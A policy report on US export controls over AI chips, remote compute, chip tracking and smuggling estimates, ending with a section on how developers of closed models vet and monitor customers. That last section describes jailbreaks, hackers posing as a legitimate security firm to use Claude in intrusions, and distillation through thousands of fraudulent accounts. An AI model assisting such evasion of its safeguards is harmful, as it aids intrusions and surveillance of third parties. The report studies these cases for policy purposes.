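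Under the proposal, an American provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, identify the beneficial owners, and make its foreign resellers do the same. These identity checks would have applied to purchases of any size, even the rental of one small server. A provider would also have had to report any foreign customer's training run that could produce a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could have banned or restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

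Comments closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Trump removed the basis for the AI reports when he revoked Biden's order. The identity checks rest on an order Trump himself issued, so he could still revive them.

Export law gives BIS power over the export, reexport and transfer of items, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend that power to the use of those items over a network. BIS would still have to write rules before any restrictions could take effect. The House passed the bill in January 2026. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

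BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but then issued a rule on remote access without it. A data center challenging the rule could cite BIS's earlier position. BIS can reply that the rule formally controls chips, and that export licenses have always depended on what happens to the goods. That argument works well for a new shipment but less well for chips that have been in the same rack for two years, which the rule also covers.

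### Section 744.24

Section 744.24 of the export regulations took effect on November 19, 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury also oversees banks' customer checks.

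Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers now needs a license if they know the items are going to a data center outside the United States that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. No license exceptions apply. A company counts if its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in one of those places. According to a calculation in the National Law Review, four of Nvidia's GB300 racks are enough to cross the threshold.

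If a Chinese-owned company in Europe applies to buy 1,000 B300 chips, BIS will presumptively refuse, but it will review an application to rent them case by case. The difference makes sense if one accepts Heim and Egan's point that a provider can cut off a customer's access. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not published the factors it will weigh in these reviews.

The rule also does not cover data centers in the United States. Chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not limit how many a Chinese company may rent there, even though the US government has more power over a provider in Virginia than over one in Johor. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia provider.

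BIS treats data centers as linked if they share workloads and operate as one pool, even if only software connects them, and it adds up their compute. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by putting 400 chips in each of two towns and running them together. But three unconnected companies that each rent out 11 million TPP to the same Chinese customer do not seem to count as linked, and the rule does not set up the comparison of customer lists that Heim and Egan recommended.

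**Indirect customers.** Compute counts if it goes "to or for" a covered company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes cases where a customer from elsewhere trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the last case might cover a European developer with one paying user in Shanghai, and it isn't clear how much of the developer's compute would then count.

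**Later changes of use.** If a data center starts serving covered companies above the threshold after it has its chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. This duty also applies to a company that bought the data center secondhand and to an American cloud company operating abroad. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient about this rule in writing.

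**Recommender systems.** No license is needed for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as online shops and video apps do. A system that generates anything new does not qualify. The supplier must file a report on the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten noticed that one passage in the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by requiring operators serving such systems to get a license after 90 days. Providers will find the exemption hard to enforce, because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos one day and train a language model the next.

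**Existing services.** Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips. The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer. Some operators may feel misled, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in May 2026 guidance that bona fide data centers that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop ongoing use.

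BIS presumes that a chip seller knows of a prohibited use if the data center withholds information on its customer checks, or is willing but unable to provide enough. That information has to cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. The seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before shipping. A seller that can't do so loses the sale, and a data center that discloses too little about its customers may find that nobody will supply it.

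### One data center and three customers

Suppose an operator has 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips in Finland and 400 in Sweden, and its software moves jobs between the two sites, so BIS would call them linked. Finland and Sweden need no license on account of their location. The operator has three large customers, all of whom signed up before November 2026:

| Customer | Chips rented | TPP | Connection to a D:5 country |
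|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish hospital group | 300 | 16.2 million | None |
| Dutch software company | 80 | 4.3 million | Trains a model for a retailer headquartered in Shenzhen |
| Irish robotics company | 150 in Finland, 100 in Sweden | 13.5 million | A company in Hangzhou owns it through Singapore and Luxembourg |

The hospital group rents the most and needs no further attention. The problem is the Irish company, whose 150 chips in Finland come to only 8.1 million TPP but whose total passes 12 million when the chips in Sweden are included.

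The operator could easily miss the connection between the Irish customer and the Hangzhou company. Suppose the Hangzhou company holds 60% of the Singapore company, which holds 60% of the Luxembourg company, which holds 60% of the Irish one. The Hangzhou company's share of the Irish company's profits is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so a clerk who looks only for stakes of at least 25% would approve the customer. But a majority owner usually controls a company, so the Hangzhou company would usually control all three. To catch this, the clerk has to trace control at each step rather than multiply the stakes.

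Now an American manufacturer wants to sell the operator 20 more servers and asks for its customer checks. If these show the Hangzhou parent, the manufacturer knows of the restricted use and must apply for a license before it ships. If the operator declines to share them, the manufacturer has a red flag and the presumption that goes with it. If the operator did its checks badly and reports an Irish customer with a Singapore owner, the manufacturer will probably ship, and may not have broken the rules unless something else looked wrong. The operator still needs its own license by February 17 to keep serving the Irish company.

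The operator might prefer to cut the Irish company to 210 chips, or 11.3 million TPP. Whether that solves the problem depends on whether BIS counts the Irish and Dutch companies together. The Dutch company's 4.3 million TPP is at least partly for a Shenzhen client, and the combined total is 15.7 million. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding them up. Katten writes of compute for "a" restricted company and advises clients to track it for each customer group, and the rule's preamble also uses the singular. Until BIS settles this, a cautious operator will add the two companies' compute together.

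Under an older test that also applies, BIS objects if a Chinese-owned company uses more than half of a data center's compute. The Irish company passes because it uses 18% of this one. If it rented 60 of a small operator's 100 chips, it would fail that test with 3.2 million TPP, far below the new threshold.

### Objections and replies

Cloud customers pay for privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme is compatible with this privacy because it needs only what the provider already has for billing, such as chip-hours and the way the customer wants its chips connected. This is convincing for code and data, but the provider also collects home addresses and dates of birth, and it reports people partly for their ties to a country, which will affect many who have done nothing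 wrong. The scheme is also limited in checking end use. A provider that can't look inside a job can tell roughly whether a customer is training a model but not what the model is for, so it has to rely more on what the customer says as privacy increases.

The cost is harder to judge. Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim thought cloud checks would be cheap because their threshold would affect few customers and a few rich providers. Section 744.24 has a much lower threshold of 12 million TPP. A cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 15 times that. If BIS counts each company separately, an operator can still skip most of the work, because a customer renting 20 chips can't reach the threshold. If BIS adds all covered companies together,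 the operator has to trace the owners of small customers too. Most of the cost could therefore depend on how BIS interprets the ambiguous example.

Checking a large customer is a minor expense for a provider. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting the 758 H100s that reach the threshold costs about $13 million a year, so the provider can afford several days of a lawyer's time to check the customer.

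Some owners can't be traced, especially where registries are secret or out of date. Egan and Heim hoped for some help from a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that would have required companies registered in the United States to disclose who controls them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule now provides much less information. Section 744.24 handles the problem by requiring the data center to provide sufficient information or lose its suppliers. This will keep out front companies that can't produce documents, but also some honest firms from places with poor records, and it won't stop companies with good forgeries.

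Heim and Egan warned that a blanket ban would send Chinese customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own chips. The 2026 rule partly addresses the first concern because it covers American chips in any foreign provider's data center, so customers can't avoid it by moving to a provider in another country. They could turn to Chinese chips instead, though BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules too. The second concern remains, because a Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has one more reason to buy from Huawei at home, and BIS can do little about that.

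### How much do banks' checks catch?

Banks have checked customers for decades, but nobody has a good estimate of the share of money launderers they catch, because nobody knows how many there are. The closest figure is a 2011 estimate by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. This understates the effect of the checks because it leaves out criminals whom banks turned away or deterred, and reflects failures by police and courts after banks reported suspicious activity. Even so, the figure would probably be higher if the checks stopped most dirty money.

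*Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes a better test of the checks themselves. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing their identities, and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Cloud providers rely on documents from firms like these when they trace a customer's owner through holding companies.

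Thresholds can be harder to evade with compute than with money. A launderer can break $1 million into about 100 deposits of just under $10,000 and lose almost nothing, but a developer that splits a training run among unconnected data centers loses a great deal of speed because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to split, because separate copies can answer separate users. A threshold on rented compute therefore probably limits training more than use.

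There are also few enough customers for the government to test the system directly. Egan and Heim suggested spot checks on the companies that rent large clusters. Commerce could go further and repeat the shell company experiment. Investigators would set up front companies in several countries and try to rent 800 chips from each of the larger foreign data centers. The failure rate would be the share of data centers that agreed without identifying the real owner.

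## Checks on chips after delivery

A front company that gets past a seller's questions still has to put the chips somewhere. After delivery, BIS or the seller can inspect the chips in person, ask the buyer to report on them, or have the chips transmit their location. All of these methods are better for determining where a chip is than what it is being used for.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
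|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The chips were there that day and the buyer's account of them was plausible | Where they go next, and what they compute when nobody is watching |
| Buyer's report | The buyer has signed a statement and may face penalties if it is false | Whether the statement is true |
| Location signal | A particular chip is within a certain distance of a known point | Who is using the chip over a network, and for what |

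Knowing where a chip is gives BIS most of the information it needs about diversion, but little about repression or military use, which can happen in the building the buyer named.

### The supercomputers of the 1990s

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licenses for most high-performance computers sold to civilian customers abroad and left exporters to work out which customers were civilian. The next year, several machines went without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded with a law that covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling buyers in those countries any computer that could perform more than 2 billion operations per second, well below what a present-day phone can do. The department then had to check each of these computers after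 delivery.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covered the first year. Exporters had reported 390 machines, and officials had completed checks on 104 of them (27%). They had checked 103 of the 199 machines outside China, but only one of the 191 in China. China had refused visits on grounds of sovereignty until it reached an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998, and it still refused them for the 105 machines shipped earlier. Another 82 had been shipped without the end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, because American rules did not yet require exporters to get one.

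Commerce told Congress that all 104 results were favorable. Because the department counted only completed checks, that total left out an unfinished one in which officials had already found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

Visiting officials noted the computer's serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who could use the machine remotely and why, and considered whether security was too tight for an ordinary business. But Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO in *Export Controls*, said that such visits "do not verify computer end use". An official who sees a computer running weather models cannot tell what it ran the night before.

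Buyers could also get around the speed limit by linking computers into clusters, and GAO's *Export Controls* of December 2000 criticized the government for looking only at individual computers. Commerce expected that checking all of them would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper, but it gave GAO no analysis of when that would happen.

Agencies objected to 101 of the 938 proposed sales, mostly because of possible military or weapons work. The notices also led to an early dispute over repression, when the State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights and foreign policy grounds and Commerce disputed that these grounds were permissible.

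### What later visits established

For other dual-use goods, Commerce chooses which deliveries to check. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), it approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and completed 428 checks, equal to about 6% of the number of licenses. Officials rated about 350 of the checks (82%) favorable. In 62 of those cases no official had seen the item, so more than one in six favorable ratings depended on the company's word or its records. When agents visited a Russian importer of thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were out on demonstration, and the agents gave the company a favorable rating after talking to it.

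GAO's auditors then spoke to 25 of the companies. Nine said the American officials had not raised the license conditions, and only five had a copy of them. Most of the agents GAO surveyed had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together made up 89% of the checks. An agent without that training can count servers but would struggle to judge what they are used for.

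Unfavorable results had little effect. After 81 unfavorable results worldwide, Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list, but those companies could still get licenses. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started with a check. One senior official described an unfavorable result as the opinion of two individuals. Even if that is fair, Commerce was giving little weight to the kind of record that screeners need.

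Follow-up was still poor two decades later. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives these totals for China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Checks selected |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The total is 642 checks for 9.3 million exports, or about one for every 14,600. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often chips are checked. The backlog is harder to excuse. BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, and its officers had never made the visit in 23 of them. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS had not opened investigative leads in five cases or added the Chinese parties to its watch list in 13. Its managers learned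 about the problem from the auditors because their case-tracking software cannot send reminders.

The 23 missed checks covered goods worth only $1.75 million, about the price of four or five AI servers. They are more worrying for what they suggest about BIS's ability to check thousands of servers in Southeast Asia.

Money is part of the explanation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared BIS's budget with smugglers' earnings. BIS had about $191 million a year, including about $55 million for enforcement, while smugglers had made an estimated $140 million from just three deals described in the press. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for fiscal year 2026. The same month, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) urged Commerce to improve its workforce planning.

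### Megaspeed

By counting the chips at a customer's sites, a seller can find that some are unaccounted for, as happened with Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites holding the equivalent of about 86,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists the remaining 50,000 as allegedly diverted. Some could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

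Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but a seller doesn't need such proof to cut off a customer.

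The US Commerce Department did not put the company on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia's ban. By then, reports of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive had made the company notorious, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. Commerce had not listed anyone since October 2025, according to the Reuters story *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

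Commerce listed six other companies that it linked to Megaspeed. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba and had lent money to a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips and plans to contest the listing. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed is still open, and the public doesn't know where the 50,000 chips are.

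### How many chips reached China

All estimates of chip smuggling extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of companies involved and the size of their orders, thousands of times and records the spread of results. If the median is right, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, though CNAS's range is 1% to 40%.

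As a partial check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", which seems right, since sellers may advertise chips that they don't have or that other sellers are also advertising.

Epoch's estimate is newer and covers everything through the end of 2025. Its median for the total is 660,000 H100-equivalents (newer chips count as several H100s), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch used two methods to reach the estimate.

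One starts with chips leaving legitimate sellers. Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. It then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. The estimate is very sensitive to this last step. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China:

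- if investigators detect 25% of smuggling, the true total is 520,000;
- if they detect 80%, it is about 163,000;
- if they detect 10%, it is 1.3 million.

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling investigators catch. Epoch's central guess is 25%, partly because investigators catch roughly a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud.

Epoch's other calculation estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods use some of the same cases and the sales calculation takes its main assumptions from CNAS.

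A few large cases dominate the evidence. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 89%, so a single acquittal could change the count a great deal. Courts have so far tested little of it:

| Case | Amount alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, with $510 million specifically traced to China | US indictment |
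| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | US criminal investigation |
| Three people in Singapore | $390 million of servers | Singapore fraud charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100 chips | Plea deal in the United States |

In October 2026 Nvidia described the diversion that authorities and the press had found as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, in which the alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the computing power China had acquired legally or made itself. Nvidia's description would be accurate only if most of the allegations turned out to be false. In the Senate, however, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China.

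### Signals from the chip

A location signal relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. It could be in Johor but not on Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is about 1,900 kilometers from Singapore. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 kilometers, so the chip could be in China, but a congested network in Johor could cause the same delay. The method can prove that a chip is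 nearby but not that it is in China.

A chip that doesn't respond to location checks may be in China, still in its crate, or in an offline data center. CNAS suggested requiring regular proof of location as a condition of the export license, so that a buyer whose chips didn't respond would have to explain why. This would also help investigators trace a missing chip back to the company that sold it.

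Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers specializing in AI would have to use it, so that Nvidia could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone may have imported more than that. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to a provider that refuses.

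The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached a prohibited user. As drafted, it would let them track chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength. If a chipmaker could comply by collecting signed statements, the law would add little to what sellers already do.

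The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the bill's sponsors were still trying to get it into the final act, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

### Security, sovereignty and cost

Any program that responds to outside requests gives hackers another target, and buyers may suspect that it does more than its maker admits. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia denied. Supporters of location checks can reply that a timed exchange reveals only that a certain chip is near a certain server. This is a good answer for a minimal design, but a weaker one for software like Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors how customers' chips are performing.

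Foreign governments may also object to an American company, and through it the US government, watching computers on their territory. China's refusals in the 1990s concerned visits by American officials, and a signal is less intrusive than a visit. A seller can make the signal a condition of sale, which buyers can refuse by not buying. But buyers that have done nothing wrong have the most reason to resent the check, and a country that wants its own AI industry free of American supervision may buy Chinese chips instead.

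The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia had already told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

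According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that signals are the cheapest of the bill's three options. The alternative, counting chips by hand, is slow. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were all in eight-chip servers, an inspector spending one minute on each server would need 283 hours, or about seven working weeks, and would have to start again if anyone moved the chips.

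The strongest complaint may be that location is the wrong thing to check, since a company in Shanghai can remotely train a model on a chip in Johor that passes every location check. The bill also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a license before it could connect. That would give the US government a way to disable chips abroad, and it would give foreign buyers much better grounds for their existing objections to tracking.

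### Buyers with no record

Huang told the senators that smuggling happened at the level of "our customers' customers' customer", and Epoch notes that every diversion case it collected went through middlemen. Many of these companies were too new or obscure to have a record. Megaspeed was founded in 2023, after the chip controls began, so a search that year of its past conduct would have found nothing.

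A clean record means little if most offenders also have one. For illustration, suppose that 50 of 1,000 trading companies (5%) would divert chips, and that 10% of these diverters and 2% of the honest companies have a bad record. The screener flags 5 diverters and 19 honest companies. Of the 976 companies left, 45 would divert chips. The search has lowered the risk only from 5% to 4.6%, which hardly justifies the effort. In the earlier illustration about states, where most misusers had a bad record, a clean one lowered the risk from 20% to 6%.

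Current facts about a middleman are more useful for screening than its history. US prosecutors say the company at the center of the Supermicro case could not have stored or used as many servers as it was buying. A seller that had asked to see its power supply and floor space might have found this out before shipping. BIS's red flag about power and cooling is aimed at buyers like this, and the test works even on newly registered companies.

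Checks after delivery can also create records where none exist. If investigators traced each missing chip to the distributor that sold it, chipmakers could use those records to screen distributors. A distributor with a large business has more to lose from a bad record than a shell company does. BIS would have to act on the records faster than it acted on its 99 open cases.

Information about how the chips are used is most likely to come from people inside the data center. An engineer who works there may know which company is renting the chips and what it is training on them, which neither a site visit nor a location signal can reliably establish. CNAS proposed rewarding whistleblowers who report export violations, modeled on a US securities fraud program that has led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

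## Deciding who may use a closed AI model

The developer of a closed model, unlike a chip maker, can see what its customers ask for, and it can turn a customer away at several points:

| Filter | What the developer relies on | How a bad customer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, country of the payment card | An intermediary in a permitted country |
| Ownership | Company registries, the customer's own statements | A front company, or ties other than ownership |
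| Identity | A passport or driver's license | A genuine person who works for the wrong employer |
| Declared purpose | An application form | A plausible lie |
| Monitoring | Requests and answers | Requests that look harmless one at a time |

If the first four filters each independently stopped half of the dangerous customers, about 6% would get through. But a well-prepared front company, such as an Irish company with an Irish bank card, a real employee and a believable business plan, can pass all four, so the fourth check adds much less than the first. Monitoring is more independent of the other filters because it looks at what the customer does.

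### Location and ownership

OpenAI's list of supported places in 2024 omitted countries including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela, according to heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese*. The list covers the company's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that use or offer the service elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan, which the Taliban rule, and Azerbaijan, which Freedom House scores about as low as China, so it is not a test of human rights. Separate American sanctions restrict dealings with the Taliban, but no comparable rule covers Azerbaijan's police.

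A published list of supported countries restricts access only if the developer enforces it. In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China that they would lose API access on July 9. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that the company had apparently been answering their requests until then, although it did not officially support the country. Heise online reported that companies were also running servers abroad to reach OpenAI's models and reselling the service inside China.

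OpenAI now blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country, and a payment method is harder to disguise than an internet address. Location checks also block people who should have access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that travelers may still get an error after returning home from an unsupported country.

Before September 2025, Anthropic's terms already barred use from unsupported regions, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations that such companies control, wherever they operate, including any in which companies headquartered in unsupported regions directly or indirectly own more than 50%.

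Anthropic's main reason was that the law in places like China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such a company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore end up building tools for the Chinese military. Anthropic also feared that these companies would distill its models and then compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. This second concern is partly commercial because Anthropic is one of those trusted companies.

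Under this rule, Anthropic predicts a customer's conduct from the legal system its owner lives under, not from the customer's own record. There is a decent argument for this, because a clean record means little if the owner later comes under secret pressure. The drawback is that the German sales office of a Shenzhen toy maker gets the same answer as a military contractor.

An exact 50–50 joint venture with a Chinese company does not cross Anthropic's 50% line, although BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would have applied at exactly 50%. Anthropic could still refuse the venture if the Chinese partner controlled it. The control test matters more than the percentage because it would also catch a customer like the Irish robotics company with the Hangzhou parent. However, Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it traces owners, and customers who reach its Claude models through Amazon's,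 Google's or Microsoft's cloud deal with it less directly.

Google's published list of supported regions for its Gemini API leaves out mainland China. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published an ownership rule like Anthropic's. If so, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin could be allowed to use Google's and OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's.

### Identity and declared purpose

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or driver's license before they could use "certain capabilities", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. An outside company, Persona, handles the check, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that people who fail can try again. OpenAI asks for identity documents occasionally, to confirm that a user is eligible, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being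 asked to verify my identity?*

An identity check makes it harder to open thousands of accounts, because each one needs a different person's document. It does much less to stop a single determined user. Intelligence officers have valid passports, and a passport does not show who employs its holder or what they are planning.

In cybersecurity, developers have to ask about purpose, because someone looking for a hole in a program may intend either to patch it or to break in. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much the answer can affect what a model will do. Given one published vulnerability, GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards declined to write code to exploit it. For a customer approved for "trusted access", it wrote the code but would not run it against a live target. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live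 targets and used it to break into a local test service.

OpenAI allows approved customers to use such programs only on systems that they own or have permission to test. It has no registry where it can check for that permission. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had posed as a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They used Claude against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them before Anthropic banned the accounts.

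### Monitoring and false alarms

Once a customer is using the model, the developer can run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers for Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic expected this to annoy users but accepted it, because a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) might then reach only the harmless tasks that the classifiers had also been blocking.

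False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 cybersecurity requests is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful. That many false alarms may be tolerable if a blocked user gets an answer from a weaker model, as happens with Fable 5, but they would make blocked requests a very poor basis for closing accounts.

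The same arithmetic explains why developers loosen the filter for vetted customers. If harmful requests were ten times rarer among these customers, about 99.9% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Monitoring also takes away some of customers' privacy. Anthropic adopted a policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change has "real costs for us with customers." According to Botcrawl, OpenAI has warned that it may limit its more permissive models where it has less visibility into their use, such as when it does not retain customers' data or when customers use another company's platform.

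### Accounts that got past the filters

Developers publish some of the cases they catch. These are the developers' own selections, and undetected accounts are missing, so the numbers are minimums.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users said the tool monitored Western social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government and sent reports to Chinese authorities. It seemed to run on another company's open-weight model, so its makers probably still had the tool after the ban, though they lost ChatGPT's help with the code.

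In October 2025 OpenAI reported more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people labeled "high-risk". Another wanted plans for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. OpenAI banned the accounts and said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. It does not offer ChatGPT in China, so these users had got past its location filter, and OpenAI caught them through monitoring.

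In the largest published case, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could train their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach unaided, so most of the accounts would have looked ordinary individually.

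Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It did not offer Claude in China, and its ownership rule had been in place for five months, but 24,000 accounts got past both restrictions. Anthropic could ban the accounts but could not recover the answers Claude had already given them. It attributed the accounts to competing companies using internal evidence that outsiders can't check. But in the same month, Google described a similar campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model.

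### Vetted access for the most capable models

Developers block access to their most dangerous capabilities by default and approve customers one at a time. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

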